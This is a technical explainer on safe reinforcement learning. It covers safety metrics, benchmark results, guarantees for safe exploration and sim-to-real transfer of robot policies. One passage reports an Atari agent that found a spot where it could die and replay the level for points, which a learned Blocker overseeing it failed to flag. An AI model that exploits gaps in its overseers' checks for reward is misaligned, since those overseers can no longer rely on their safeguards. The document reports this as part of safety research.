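| Excess cost at the start (safety jump-start: −75%) | 392 | 98 | Pretrained |
| Episode from which the agent stays safe | 5 | 7 | Scratch |

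### Final cost and cost rate

*Final-policy cost* is the average cost per episode after training. This example uses the ninth episode's cost in its place. Both agents finish below 8, so both pass, and they would still pass if every earlier episode had a cost of 1,000.

Ray and colleagues proposed the *cost rate* to cover the rest of training. It is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps the agent has taken, which is 765 / 9,000 = 0.085 for the scratch agent and 270 / 9,000 = 0.030 for the pretrained one. The average training episode meets the budget if the cost rate times the episode length is at most d. In this example, the rate must be 0.008 or less, and both agents are well above that.

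Ray and colleagues argue that a lower cost rate directly means fewer unsafe events. They count all costs, including those within the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. Stooke and colleagues count only the cost above the budget. This total excess cost is 703 units for the agent trained from scratch and 201 for the pretrained one.

Unlike total excess cost, the cost rate falls as a run goes on. If the pretrained agent continued at 7 unsafe steps per episode, its rate would reach 0.008 after another 198 episodes, and its average training episode would then meet the budget despite the violations in the first six episodes. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a very long run can "average away" bad early behaviour, and that an agent whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

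Their rule ranks any agent that exceeds the limit at the end of training below every agent that meets it. The cost rate only helps to rank the agents that meet the limit. If the pretrained agent had finished at 9 instead of 7, it would rank below the scratch agent, even though it accumulated little more than a third as much cost.

### Peaks and unbroken stretches

The *largest cost in any iteration* is the highest average cost of any policy during training. Good behaviour later can't lower it, so it is a natural check on guarantees that cover the whole of training. Wendl and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a method that can hand control to a cautious policy. With a chosen probability, the method satisfies the constraint in every training episode. However, the constraint applies to expected cost, and a policy with an expected cost of 7 will sometimes incur a cost of 15 in one episode,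 so a single high-cost episode does not disprove the guarantee.

None of these measures distinguishes 100 brief contacts with a hazard from one stay of 100 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that does, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC):

$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right]$$

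D is a batch of episodes, τ is one episode in it, l_τ is the episode's length and m_τ is its longest unbroken series of unsafe steps. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. Divide the longest unsafe stretch in each episode by the episode's length.
3. Keep the largest result from each batch.
4. If the worst cases matter most, keep only the highest share of these values, such as the top tenth.
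5. Average the values that remain.

In the invented log, every batch contains one episode. Without step 4, the scratch agent's EMCC for the first third is (0.030 + 0.021 + 0.015) / 3 = 0.022, and the pretrained agent's is 0.063.

Eckel and colleagues kept the top tenth and tested five algorithms, with three runs each. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where a simple robot moves in a circle, CPO's final policy had an average cost of 13, well under the limit of 25. But its EMCC for the first third of training was 0.57, meaning that in the worst tenth of batches, the longest unsafe stretch averaged 57% of an episode. On the same task, SAC-Lagrangian had almost twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a lower EMCC in every third of training.

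EMCC generally fell over time for the on-policy algorithms, which suggests that their most dangerous exploration happens early. The off-policy algorithms showed no clear trend, and their EMCC sometimes rose towards the end.

An agent that ignores the constraint can also have a low EMCC. In Circle2D, a small task, the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight into the circle. At one difficulty level, its final policy took 9 unsafe steps in a 50-step episode, nearly twice the limit of 5. But its EMCC in the last two thirds of training was 0.18, the lowest of the five algorithms. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

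EMCC also counts long unsafe stretches as worse than repeated short ones. This makes sense for an overheating motor, but less so for collisions. The scratch agent's first episode has 400 unsafe steps and no stretch longer than 30, so the agent must have entered hazards at least 14 times. If each entry were a crash, few people would consider this the safer start.

### Comparing a pretrained start with learning from scratch

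*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) introduced two measures of what an agent gains from earlier training. *Safety jump-start* is how much closer the agent's expected cost is to the budget in the first episodes than that of an agent learning from scratch. *Δ time to safety* is the difference in how many interactions the two agents need to become safe.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express the jump-start as a percentage change in excess cost. If C is the cost of the first episode, the excess is E = max(0, C − d), and

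$$\text{safety jump-start}=\frac{E_{\text{pretrained}}-E_{\text{scratch}}}{E_{\text{scratch}}}$$

The budget in the log is d = 8, so the excess is 400 − 8 = 392 from scratch and 106 − 8 = 98 after pretraining. The jump-start is (98 − 392) / 392 = −75%. A pretrained agent that starts at or under the budget has a jump-start of −100%, however far under it is.

This follows Zubia and colleagues' verbal definition. Their printed formula uses the larger of d and the total cost, without subtracting d. It would give −73.5% here, and even a perfectly safe start would reach only (8 − 400) / 400 = −98%. They describe −100% as a fully safe transfer, so they probably intended the verbal definition.

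The percentage can mislead when the scratch agent starts close to the budget. If it starts at 12 unsafe steps and the pretrained agent at 20, the jump-start is +200%, although the difference is only 8 steps. If the scratch agent starts within the budget, the percentage is undefined.

It also varies with the target environment. Zubia and colleagues pretrained policies in simulation and used them to guide new agents on robots with different mass and friction. In one case, the jump-start averaged −64% across these robots but was +86% on the worst one, where the guided agent started with considerably more cost than an agent learning from scratch.

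Zubia and colleagues define time to safety as the first episode from which the cost stays within the budget. This is episode 5 for the scratch agent and episode 7 for the pretrained one, so pretraining delayed safety by two episodes, or 2,000 steps. One bad episode can change the result considerably. If the scratch agent's eighth episode had cost 9 instead of 5, its time to safety would have been episode 9. The measure also ignores the size of the violations, which is why the pretrained agent does badly on it. The pretrained agent was only slightly over budget in episodes 5 and 6, after the scratch agent had already done most of its damage.

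### What the benchmarks found

Safety Gym was the first widely used attempt to measure all this on common tasks. Besides Car, it has a simpler robot called Point and a four-legged one called Doggo. Besides reaching goals, the robots can press buttons or push a box. Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels, one without unsafe elements and two with increasing numbers of them. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per environment, and gave Doggo ten times as many steps as the other robots. Averaged over the 18 environments with unsafe elements, the results relative to unconstrained PPO were:

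| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The last two columns measure different things, because the cost rate includes cost within the budget and the excess does not. The gap between them therefore doesn't mean that PPO-Lagrangian was nearly ten times less safe during training than at the end. Suppose plain PPO incurs a cost of 100 per episode. An agent that incurs a cost of exactly 25, its budget, in every episode then has an excess of 0% and a cost rate of 25%, without a single violation. The averages alone don't show how often an agent exceeded its budget during training.

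Safety scores also need to be read alongside the return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's final excess cost was 2.1% of PPO's, but its return was zero. Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely at all, although the unconstrained ones learned to walk well.

In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues extended the comparison to 16 algorithms and 54 environments, including tasks with several agents. They also classified episode costs during training by how far they were from the limit. PPO-Lagrangian swung between "strongly unsafe" and "strongly safe" more than CPO did, and adding PID control to the multiplier reduced the time spent in the strongly unsafe range.

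Ji and colleagues list the costs of the final policies on 20 navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian was over the limit in 6 of them, CPO in 12 and the PID method in 11. Based on these costs, a reader would probably choose PPO-Lagrangian over the PID method, even though the training results favor the PID method.

Averaging across tasks can hide failures too. Ji and colleagues state that all the safe algorithms met the cost limit on average in the velocity tasks, where robots have to run without exceeding a set speed. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost over six robots was 98% of the limit, but its cost for the humanoid was 238% of the limit.

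*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes another suite, which sets the cost limit to zero and includes drones, robot arms and hazards that chase the robot. Even with that limit, CPO and the Lagrangian methods rarely achieved zero violations.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained an ordinary agent, DrQ-v2, to drive around randomly generated car-racing tracks from images. It spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning, the equivalent of 50 full episodes. This did no real damage because the track was in a video game. DrQ-v2 is also not a constrained algorithm. It received 10 points for each new piece of track and lost 1 for driving onto the grass, so it had little incentive to stay on the track.

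Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe steps during training for their own methods, which train inside a simulator learned from recorded driving. But a person first had to drive 600 episodes on the "real" track to produce the recordings, and sometimes left the road on purpose so that the simulator could be trained on examples of failure. The reported zero counts only the agent's steps, so a fair comparison with DrQ-v2 would add the unsafe steps in the recordings.

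### How little a few clean trials prove

Kazantzidis and colleagues evaluated each finished policy over ten trials, which is a common number in this field. Suppose a policy passes all ten. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

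| Trials, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ten clean trials are compatible with a policy that fails about once in four attempts. A single failure in the ten would raise the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to 39%. With no failures in n trials, the bound is close to 3/n for large n, so showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials.

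The same formula applies to training runs. Researchers often train an algorithm three times with different random seeds. Even if all three produce a safe policy, the bound on the share of runs that would fail is still 63%. Testing each policy for another thousand episodes would give more information about those policies but would hardly change this number. The formula also holds only if conditions stay the same. It gives no bound for a new robot or a different floor, and it doesn't apply directly to episodes during training, when the policy keeps changing.

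A CMDP budget needs a different check because it limits the average cost, not the probability of failure. Suppose the budget is 8, and ten episodes have a mean cost of 5 with a standard deviation of 6. The standard error is 6/√10 ≈ 1.9, so the usual 95% upper bound on the mean is 5 + 1.83 × 1.9 ≈ 8.5, slightly above the budget. With 40 episodes and the same mean and standard deviation, the bound falls to about 6.6, and the policy passes.

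This calculation works when costs vary moderately between episodes, but it can fail badly when they are rare and large. The policy in the earlier example, which spends one whole episode in 40 inside a hazard, has an expected cost of 25, three times the budget here. Yet there is a 78% chance that ten test episodes will all have zero cost. The sample mean and standard error would then both be zero, and the policy would look perfectly safe.

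The pass-or-fail bound is more cautious in that case. After ten episodes with no cost, up to 26% of episodes could still be unsafe, and each could cost up to 1,000, so the expected cost could be as high as 259. Without further assumptions, it takes 373 episodes with no cost to show with 95% confidence that the expected cost is below 8.

Comparing two methods can take far fewer trials than estimating how often each one fails. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested whether an agent stays on the road more reliably when people say which driving clips are unsafe as well as which they prefer. Ten trials per policy were enough to find a clear reduction in time on the grass (p = 0.0036), but too few to estimate precisely how often either policy leaves the road.

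## What must be known before the first real step

Although enough trials without a failure can show that a finished policy rarely fails, an agent cannot learn from any number of trials what will happen the first time it does something new.

### Two plants that look the same

Suppose an agent controls the valves in one of two chemical plants but doesn't know which. The plants give identical sensor readings and respond identically to every action except opening valve 3, which raises output in the first plant and bursts a pipe in the second.

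Until the agent opens valve 3, it receives the same data in both plants, so it behaves the same way in both. Let p be the probability that it ever opens the valve. It then has probability p of bursting the pipe in the second plant and probability 1 − p of forgoing the extra output in the first. These probabilities add to 1, so an agent with a 10% chance of bursting the pipe in the second plant has a 90% chance of missing the best policy in the first. A better algorithm can't change this, because the agent can't tell the plants apart before it opens the valve.

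An agent can't always refuse to act. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with only two actions, neither of which the agent has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Even where doing nothing is possible, it is a safe default only if someone already knows that it is safe, and it isn't safe for a helicopter in mid-air.

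Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to approach the best achievable performance in any computable environment has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, every possible event eventually either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too limited to destroy itself. It still counts as "optimal" because the definition considers only what the agent can still achieve, and an agent stuck in a trap is doing as well as any agent could from there.

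One objection is that real dangers usually resemble other dangers. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that chemists know to avoid certain chemicals to which no human has ever been exposed. But chemists can do this because they know about similar substances. An agent that generalises the same way also needs prior experience and a reason to think the new case resembles the old ones.

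### What an average budget allows

The argument applies most strictly when a single unsafe step counts as a violation. A limit on expected cost leaves the agent some room to experiment, as long as it already has a safe policy.

Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and the agent knows a policy with an expected cost of 5. Before each episode, it could choose an untested policy with probability q and the known policy otherwise. The expected cost would then be at most 5(1 − q) + 1,000q, even if the untested policy spent the whole episode in hazards. This stays within the budget as long as q is at most 20/995, or about 2%.

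The agent can therefore explore without ever violating the CMDP constraint, even if about one episode in 50 is a disaster. The "zero violation" theorems below define violation the same way, so they don't rule out such disasters.

### Starting from a safe baseline policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the agent starts with a *safe baseline policy* whose expected cost c_b is known and strictly below the budget d. The agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the costs of individual actions. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, make the same assumption. Both methods are for small problems with a finite number of states S, a finite number of actions A and episodes of H steps. DOPE works as follows:

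1. Run the baseline policy for a set number of episodes and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities and costs from these counts, with a margin of error for each.
3. Add the margins to the estimated costs, so that unfamiliar actions look expensive.
4. Add a bonus to the rewards of unfamiliar actions, so that the agent has a reason to try them.
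5. Find the policy with the highest optimistic reward whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, run it for one episode, update the counts and repeat from step 2.

The pessimistic cost in step 3 is

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\beta_c(s,a)+H\,\beta_P(s,a)$$

where ĉ is the estimated cost, β_c is the margin for errors in that estimate and β_P is the margin for errors in the transition probabilities. The factor H is there because an unexpected next state can add up to H to the cost of the episode. Both margins shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries, so they are about ten times smaller after 100 tries than after one.

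Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy DOPE runs has an expected cost within the budget. This covers the whole of training, including the first episode. The price is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with running the best safe policy from the start. Over K episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most

$$\frac{S H^3}{d-c_b}\sqrt{AK}$$

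Average regret per episode therefore falls towards zero as K grows. Liu and colleagues proved a similar bound for their algorithm, OptPess-LP, but it is larger by a factor of √S. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it was so pessimistic that it chose the baseline for long periods. DOPE reduces this problem by also assuming the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. In a media-streaming task with 21 states, neither algorithm exceeded the budget, while an algorithm without the pessimistic margin exceeded it significantly.

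Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that doesn't have a strictly safe policy but knows that one exists and what its cost is. For this case they prove only that total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because episodes under budget offset episodes over it. With a budget of 25, ten episodes at a cost of 35 followed by ten at 15 would count as zero violation. They acknowledge that their algorithm for this case violates the constraint in its initial episodes.

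### Why a baseline close to the budget is expensive

Both bounds contain the gap d − c_b in the denominator. With a budget of 25, compare a baseline that costs 5 with one that costs 24:

| | Baseline cost 5 | Baseline cost 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 | 1 |
| Bound on regret, relative | 1 | 20 |
| Bound on episodes spent on the baseline, relative | 1 | 400 |
| Largest safe chance of running an untested policy | 2.0% | 0.1% |

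DOPE can leave the baseline only when some policy has a pessimistic cost within the budget. At first, even the baseline may not qualify, because its pessimistic cost includes margins of error for its own actions. With a budget of 25, these margins can total up to 20 if the baseline has a cost of 5, but must total less than 1 if it has a cost of 24. The margins shrink with the square root of the number of tries, so making them 20 times smaller takes 400 times as much data. If the baseline with a cost of 5 had to run for 100 episodes, the one with a cost of 24 would need 40,000. A small gap between the baseline's cost and the budget also slows later learning, because the margins for new actions must fit within the budget too.

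These are worst-case bounds, and Bura and colleagues found the opposite trend in their experiments, with somewhat lower regret for less conservative baselines. This may be because a baseline that uses more of the budget usually earns more reward, so the agent loses less while running it.

### Knowing only the part that matters for safety

An engineer without a safe policy may still understand exactly what makes the system unsafe. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that overheats if it moves too often. The danger depends on how often the motor has run, not on where the arm's target is. The AlwaysSafe method assumes an exact model of the variables that affect cost, but no knowledge of how the rest of the environment behaves.

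To build this model, the designer starts with the variables that directly determine the cost, adds every variable that influences them, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The agent can then calculate the expected cost of any policy that uses only these variables. Such an *abstract policy* can be safe from the first episode, but it may get less reward because it ignores all other variables.

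A policy that uses all the variables can earn more, but the agent has to estimate how some of them behave. In one test problem, the agent enters a particular state with probability 0.9. One action there gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1, so the agent can safely take this action on at most 0.1/0.9 = 11.1% of its visits. If the agent knows only that the probability of entering the state is between 0.8 and 1, and optimistically assumes 0.8, it takes the action on 12.5% of visits. Its expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which is over the budget.

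AlwaysSafe therefore calculates the highest cost the full policy could have under any model consistent with the data. If this exceeds the budget, the agent runs the abstract policy instead. A refined version first recomputes the full policy with lower budgets until its highest possible cost is within the original budget. Simão and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both versions stay within the budget in every episode, but they don't prove a bound on lost reward.

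In two small test problems, only the refined version reached the best safe policy. The simpler version never left the abstract policy, because the best policy uses almost the whole budget and even slight uncertainty makes it fail the test. According to the paper's supplement, Simão and colleagues used narrower margins of error in the experiments than the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't cover the full policies in these runs. Bura and colleagues tested AlwaysSafe on a similar three-state problem and found that it stayed within the budget but learned slowly, possibly because of wider margins.

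*Shields*, programs that block unsafe actions, often require the same kind of knowledge. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that most shielding methods assume the safety dynamics are known, and calls this a strong assumption.

### Limits on every step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, study an agent that must avoid unsafe states at every step but starts without a safe policy or model. Because zero violation is impossible in this setting, they ask how small the total can be when safe steps don't offset unsafe ones.

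The agent also has to avoid states that are safe now but from which no choice of actions rules out danger later, such as driving too fast towards a bend. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm finds these states by working backwards. It marks the unsafe states, then any state where every action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this back to the start of the episode. It treats every action in a state as safe until it observes that action leading to danger. Each combination of step, state, action and next state can reveal a new danger only once, so this happens at most S²AH times.

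Over T total steps, the algorithm's violation is at most of order √(ST) + S²AH². The √(ST) term comes from noise in the cost readings. If the agent visits each of S states T/S times, it can't reliably detect an excess smaller than about √(S/T), and T steps at that excess add up to √(ST). Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with sufficiently low regret in every environment must incur violation of order √(ST) in at least one. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the total violation stops growing with T, but the agent still incurs some while learning which states are unsafe.

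### Asking for help

An agent can also start with no knowledge if it can ask a knowledgeable mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The algorithm can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn by standard methods.

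Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to earn reward. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Over time, its average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that the right action in one state is usually right in similar states.

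The table compares these results, again without constants and logarithmic factors. The gap g is d − c_b.

| Known beforehand | Guarantee | Bound on lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| A safe policy and its cost (Liu and colleagues) | Every policy within the expected budget, with high probability | (H³/g)√(S³AK) |
| A safe policy and its cost (Bura and colleagues) | Same | (H³/g)S√(AK) |
| The cost of some safe policy, but not the policy (Liu and colleagues) | Total violation bounded, with offsetting between episodes | (H³/g)√(S³AK) |
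| Exact model of the safety-relevant variables (Simão and colleagues) | Every policy within the expected budget, with high probability | None proved |
| Only that a safe policy exists (Xiong and colleagues) | Total violation at most √(ST) + S²AH² | Grows as √T |
| A mentor and a measure of similarity (Plaut and colleagues) | Average loss and rate of asking approach zero | Grows more slowly than T |

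### Why the theorems don't reach robots

The methods for small problems keep a separate count for every state and action. A robot with continuous sensors almost never encounters the same state twice, so its counts would stay at zero or one.

Dividing a robot's sensor readings into bins doesn't help much. DOPE's bound on the baseline phase is of order S²AH⁴/g² episodes. For the media-streaming task, with 21 states (S), 2 actions (A), 10 steps (H) and a gap of 4 (g), this comes to about 550,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. A robot with ten sensor readings, each divided into ten bins, has 10¹⁰ states. With everything else unchanged, the bound would be more than 10¹⁷ times larger. DOPE also solves a linear program before each episode, with at least one variable for every combination of state, action and step.

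Generalising between similar states removes the need for counts, but the number of steps needed can still grow quickly with the number of dimensions of the state, n. In Plaut and colleagues' bound, regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Under this bound, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes 10⁴ times as many steps in one dimension and 10²² times as many in ten.

Neural networks generalise much better in practice, but they don't come with margins of error known to be valid. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* states that deep reinforcement learning typically can't guarantee that an agent will never run an unsafe policy during training. Methods for larger systems usually still have to be given something in advance. Wendl and colleagues' guarantee, for example, assumes a cautious policy that can take over. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement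 Learning* (2026) describes a learned safety filter that handles larger systems than earlier filters of its kind and needs neither known dynamics nor a set of states known to be safe. But the filter is an approximation, and an agent with no other information about valve 3 still can't know what the valve does.

### Where the knowledge comes from

**Recorded data** can provide a baseline policy and an estimate of its cost. Amodei and colleagues suggest learning a baseline from demonstrations and limiting how far exploration strays from it. But logs don't show the effects of actions nobody took. If the operators never opened valve 3, the logs from both plants are identical. Saunders and colleagues add that a policy copied from people can become unsafe wherever it deviates from them, and that further training can introduce new dangerous behaviour.

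Logs may also be insufficient to determine how far the baseline's expected cost is below the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, and 100 recorded episodes have a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 30. The 95% upper bound on the baseline's expected cost is then about 25, so the baseline might already use the whole budget.

**Human intervention** covers the actions that the agent itself proposes. Saunders and colleagues tested it on three Atari games. They defined catastrophes as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong, the agent shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and the agent losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, replaced dangerous actions with safe ones and penalized the agent each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person.

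Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker for that game had seemed to work for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could die in the top right corner of the screen and replay part of the level for more points, which the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. Correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

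The protection also had to stay in place. After mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes, because continued training made it forget the danger. The attempts stopped only when Saunders and colleagues switched off both its learning and the randomness in its actions.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour by multiplying the time per decision by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The work takes much longer if the agent already avoids most catastrophes, because the person has to wait longer for each example. At one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, it would take about 110 days. Human intervention also works only if the person can react in time, so they slowed the games down and chose catastrophes that a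 last-moment correction could prevent.

Hand-written rules apply from the first step and need no examples of failure. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports zero violations during training with formally specified constraints. But rules cover only the dangers their writers thought of. AlwaysSafe's model has the same weakness. If the engineer counts motor movements but forgets that the room can get hot, the proof no longer applies to the real arm.

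**Simulators** let the agent try the dangerous action as often as it needs to. They can show what happens when valve 3 opens, but only if their designers knew which plant they were modelling. People are especially hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate humans accurately for many tasks, and they regard tasks that involve human interaction as the most safety-critical. Even a simulator that includes every relevant danger leaves a sim-to-real gap.

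## Pretraining in simulation and allowing for its errors

Pretraining in simulation has four steps:

1. Build a simulator, usually from the known physics of the system, although an agent can also learn one from recorded data.
2. Define the cost of unsafe steps and set a budget d.
3. Train a constrained agent in the simulator until its average cost is within the budget.
4. Run the finished policy on the real system.

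Step 3 can use any constrained algorithm, such as PPO-Lagrangian or CPO. The agent still exceeds its safety budget early in training, but this does no harm in simulation. *Zero-shot transfer* means running the policy on the real system without any training there. Whether the first real episode is safe depends on the size of the sim-to-real gap and on how well the training allowed for it.

### Why a policy that is safe in simulation can be unsafe outside

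The simplest error is a wrong physical parameter. Suppose a small car learns in simulation to brake from 2 metres per second and stop 10 cm short of an obstacle. With a simulated friction coefficient of 0.8, it needs about 25 cm to stop, so it learns to brake about 35 cm from the obstacle. If the real floor has a coefficient of 0.5, the car needs about 41 cm and hits the obstacle.

A simulator may also leave out a phenomenon entirely, such as the delay before commands reach the brakes. If the delay is 0.1 seconds, a car moving at 2 m/s travels another 20 cm before it starts to slow down. Lowering the simulated friction can reproduce this extra distance at one speed but not at others, because the delay adds a distance proportional to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed.

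Even if the simulator's physics are perfect, the policy can still be unsafe if the simulation leaves out a glass door or a person who walks through the room, because the policy was never trained to avoid them.

Finally, the cost function itself may be wrong, which a more accurate simulator would not fix. In one experiment described below, a four-legged robot incurs a cost whenever a joint gets too close to the end of its range, but falling over does not itself incur a cost. The robot could stay within its cost budget both in simulation and in the real world and still fall on someone.

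Completing a task doesn't prove that a robot did it safely. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a robot may place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits, or avoid collisions while losing the margin it needs to recover from a mistake.

*Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020) is an early study of unfamiliar hazards. Knight and Achiam trained Safety Gym's Point and Doggo robots to travel down a corridor while avoiding walls they saw through a camera, then replaced the walls with poles or moving simulated people. The robots incurred a cost for touching obstacles, with a limit of 0.01 per step, or 10 per full 1,000-step episode.

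| Robot and new obstacles | Cost after training from scratch | Cost after zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| Point, people | 16 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 2.2 | 3.9 |

Three of the four transferred policies stayed under the limit even though they had never encountered the new obstacles. The fourth touched a pole on nearly every step. Knight and Achiam note that a robot that has never seen round obstacles can get stuck between them. The results for people look better partly because only the first touch of each person counted.

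The robots also received the latest reward and cost as inputs, and learned to step back after incurring a cost. Without this information, a robot could lean against a wall and keep incurring costs. This works on a real robot only if it has a sensor that detects the unsafe event.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how much harm errors in the simulator's dynamics can do. It assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same costs, rewards and starting states, and differ only in how the state responds to an action. The theory therefore largely doesn't cover people missing from the simulator or badly chosen costs.

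Let V(s) be the expected future cost of following the policy on the real system from state s. Suppose the policy runs in the simulator for t steps and on the real system from then on. Switching one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which slightly changes the next state and therefore the future cost. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the future cost changes by at most L times the distance between the simulated and real next states, discounted by γ^(t+1).

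Moving the switch from the first step to the end of the episode turns an entirely real run into an entirely simulated one. The discounts add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). The result is

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D$$

where D̄ is the average distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. If the dynamics are random, the distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other.

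Suppose γ = 0.99, the average error is 0.02, the simulated cost is 20 and the budget is 25. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99.

| L | Bound on the real cost | Within the budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 99 × 1 × 0.02 ≈ 22 | Yes |
| 5 | 20 + 99 × 5 × 0.02 ≈ 30 | Not guaranteed |

With L = 5, the policy may still be safe, but the bound can't confirm it. The average error would have to fall to about 0.01 for the policy to pass.

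In practice nobody knows L, and it can be very large. Suppose a difference of 1 cm decides whether a robot passes a hazard or gets stuck in it for the rest of the episode. At a cost of 1 per step, V rises from about 0 to about 100 within that 1 cm, so L is at least 10,000 per metre. The bound is then nearly 20,000, although the cost can't exceed 100. A long horizon also weakens the bound. With γ = 0.999 and L = 1, the same error raises it to about 40.

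The bound is still useful as a guide, because D̄ covers only the states the policy visits. Improving the simulator can reduce D̄, and so can keeping the policy in states where the simulator is already accurate.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers seldom know a robot's exact mass or the friction of every floor it will cross. *Domain randomisation* therefore trains one policy in many simulators, each with parameters drawn at random from a plausible range, so the policy can't rely on one exact value of friction. The constrained version requires the average cost over the simulators to be within the budget. It fits easily into existing software because thousands of simulators can run in parallel.

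But a policy can be within the budget on average and still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose its expected cost is 10 on each of four simulated floors and 60 on a fifth, slippery one. The average is 20, within a budget of 25. If the real floor is like the fifth, the expected cost is 60 in every episode, because a real floor doesn't change at random between episodes.

Domain randomisation can also fail when every simulator makes the same mistake. As and colleagues construct an example with two actions. Each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 on every later step, or to a state with neither. Suppose every simulator gives the first action a 55% chance of reaching the costly state and the second a 50% chance, but both real chances are five percentage points higher.

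With γ = 0.99, reaching the costly state adds 99 to the discounted cost. If the budget is 54.45, the first action just meets it in simulation (0.55 × 99 = 54.45), and the agent chooses it because it earns more. Its real cost is 0.60 × 99 = 59.4, which is over budget, whereas the second action would have met the budget in reality. More sampling from these simulators could not reveal the problem, because they all give the same expected costs.

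Widening the range of parameters doesn't always help. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened in stages the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies trained with domain randomisation exceeded the budget in the test environment at every width.

### SPiDR: adding disagreement to the cost

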